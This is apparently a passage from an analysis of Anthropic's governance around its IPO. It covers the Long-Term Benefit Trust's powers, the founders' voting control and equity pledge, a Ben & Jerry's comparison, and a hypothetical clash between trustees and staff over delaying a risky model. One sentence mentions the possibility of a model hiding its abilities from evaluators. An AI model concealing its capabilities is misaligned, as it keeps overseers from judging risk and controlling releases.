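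If the trust's consent is still necessary, founders and staff can't overrule it, and Mowshowitz is wrong. If the new charter removed that condition, he may be right. Founders would then need employees' support to abolish the trust, so employees could protect it as well as help end it. His claim is plausible, but it can't safely be treated as settled without the exact terms.

### Earlier doubts about the trust

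Mowshowitz's argument revives an older dispute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* is a forum post from when the trust elected only a minority of the board. It argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the details, and the post criticized the company for never showing that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

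Defenders replied that a limited power still counts, just as an American president has power even though Congress can override a veto or remove the president from office. They also disputed the meaning of one worrying clause, which lets large, long-standing shareholders enforce the trust agreement. They read it as a normal feature of Delaware trusts that matters only if the trustees break the rules.

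Part of the criticism no longer applies. The trust now has the right to elect a majority, and Amazon and Google, the investors whom critics most feared, hold shares that carry no vote on general matters. But the founders have gained votes on those matters. The main threat to the trust's independence may now be people inside the company, who also helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

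Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its four members in October were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. They may be excellent judges of whether executives are behaving honestly, but they would need advice from staff or outside experts on technical questions, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities.

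### The founders' pledge

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity in the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price. If they all fulfil the pledge, they will give away a total of about $112 billion at that price and keep about $4 billion each.

The pledge will hardly affect the founders' control. Their Class A shares add about 7 percentage points to their 50.1 per cent of the general vote. After giving away four-fifths of those shares, they would still have between 51 and 52 per cent of the vote, with less than 2 per cent of the company's equity. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 per cent and keep their say over the controlling vote. A gift to charity doesn't always transfer the votes either. Rijo reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*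 (2026) that Dario Amodei votes the Anthropic shares of two charities.

The pledge weakens one objection to the founders' power, that they would use it to get richer. But a founder who plans to spend $16 billion on causes they care about still has a strong reason to want the shares to be worth $32 billion. Most people would also care if their remaining $4 billion lost value.

### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

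Investors complain instead that such structures let the people in charge waste other people's money. In a 2026 paper, the law professor Jesse Fried compares OpenAI's nonprofit board with the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to a board it could not easily replace. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension investments in Unilever.

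Fried told Fortune (2026) that the Ben & Jerry's directors could act as they liked, even at great cost to Unilever, and were hard to remove. He called the arrangement ill-considered and had assumed that nobody would copy it. In his view, OpenAI then copied it by letting nonprofit directors control a business whose losses would fall on others.

The comparison describes the legal powers fairly, but it is less persuasive as an argument against them, because OpenAI's founders wanted directors who would accept commercial losses to prevent a much greater harm to the public. A board has a stronger case for imposing losses on its owner when it delays a dangerous model than when it gives up ice cream sales for a political cause.

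Both boards were also easier to defeat than their legal powers implied. Unilever got around the Ben & Jerry's board in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company, and OpenAI's staff forced their directors to back down within days. Fried's worry about directors who answer to nobody therefore applies most where the staff are easy to replace and the owner can't find a way around the board.

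### A dispute between trustees and staff

Suppose tests suggest that a new Anthropic model might help someone make a biological weapon, but the results are unclear. The chief executive, a founder, wants to release it with extra monitoring. The four directors elected by the trust vote to wait six months, and the other three vote against. When the chief executive keeps preparing for the release, the four vote to dismiss them. Most staff side with the chief executive, and many think the delay will only help a less careful rival.

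| Group | Votes | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustees | Class T | keep or replace the four directors |
| Founders | Class F | keep the dismissed chief executive on the board, but not elect a fourth director |
| Staff | Class A | vote on the same three seats, where united founders outvote them |
| Staff | Class E | vote only if the dispute falls within the limited matters |
| Amazon and Google | Class N | nothing in the general vote |

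The founders could also use their 50.1 per cent to pass a resolution calling for the chief executive's return. Under Delaware law, such a resolution would normally be only advisory, because the directors manage the company. A vacancy would make more difference, because if the trust had filled only three of its seats, the board would split three to three. Under the October charter, the chief executive could then break the tie over the release, but not over their own dismissal, where they would have a conflict of interest.

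With all seven board seats full, the formal votes favour the trustees, and the staff's only remaining leverage is a threat to leave. If most employees signed a letter making that threat, they would need to win over only one of the trustees' four directors. But the trustees can replace a director who wavers, a power nobody had over OpenAI's board in 2023. The staff would therefore also have to persuade the trustees before they seated a replacement.

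The trustees have no shares to lose and good careers elsewhere, so a falling share price would not hurt them personally. They would have more reason to worry about where the staff would go. If 3,000 employees followed the chief executive to a new company without a trust, they could build a similar model there with less oversight, so yielding might be safer. If the staff seemed more likely to scatter, or to stay for their unvested shares, the trustees could refuse to yield and accept some delay to Anthropic's next model.

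Lost revenue would add to the pressure. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so if the delayed model would have raised sales by a tenth, a six-month delay would cost about $3.4 billion in revenue. The trust's directors could accept that more easily than the departure of the people who would have to make the model safe.

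### Whether staff should have votes

Employees know things that trustees don't, such as whether a safety review took two weeks or an afternoon, and they see test results before anyone else. A director who meets the company a few times a year depends on executives for that information. Staff votes would give executives a reason to explain themselves to people who can check what they say.

Many employees also joined because they believe in Anthropic's mission, and some have made sacrifices for it. Jacob Coxon gave up all of his Anthropic equity when he resigned over the dangers of AI. A vote would let someone like Coxon oppose a decision without resigning. It would do the same for an engineer who can't risk losing a visa, or a recent recruit who would lose millions in unvested shares. A secret ballot would also measure opinion better than an open letter that colleagues and managers are asking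 everyone to sign.

The strongest objection is that staff have a lot of money at stake. If delaying a model cut the share price by a fifth, an employee with $11 million of equity, roughly the median at the listing, would lose $2.2 million on paper. Class E shares have no economic rights, but their holders still have a financial interest because they also own Class A shares, options and RSUs. The trust exists partly so that people without such a stake choose most of the directors.

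Employees also depend on the founders, who run the company and can influence their pay, promotion and projects. Executives decide whom to hire, and therefore who can vote. Many of Anthropic's staff are new, and an employee who has just joined a company because they admire its leaders is unlikely to vote against them, even in a secret ballot.

How a company distributes votes could matter as much as whether staff have any. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees had one vote, 2,651 would make a majority, most of them fairly recent recruits. If votes were proportional to equity, the richest 600 could outvote everyone else. These 600 know the company best and can most easily afford to leave it, but they also have the most to lose from a cautious decision.
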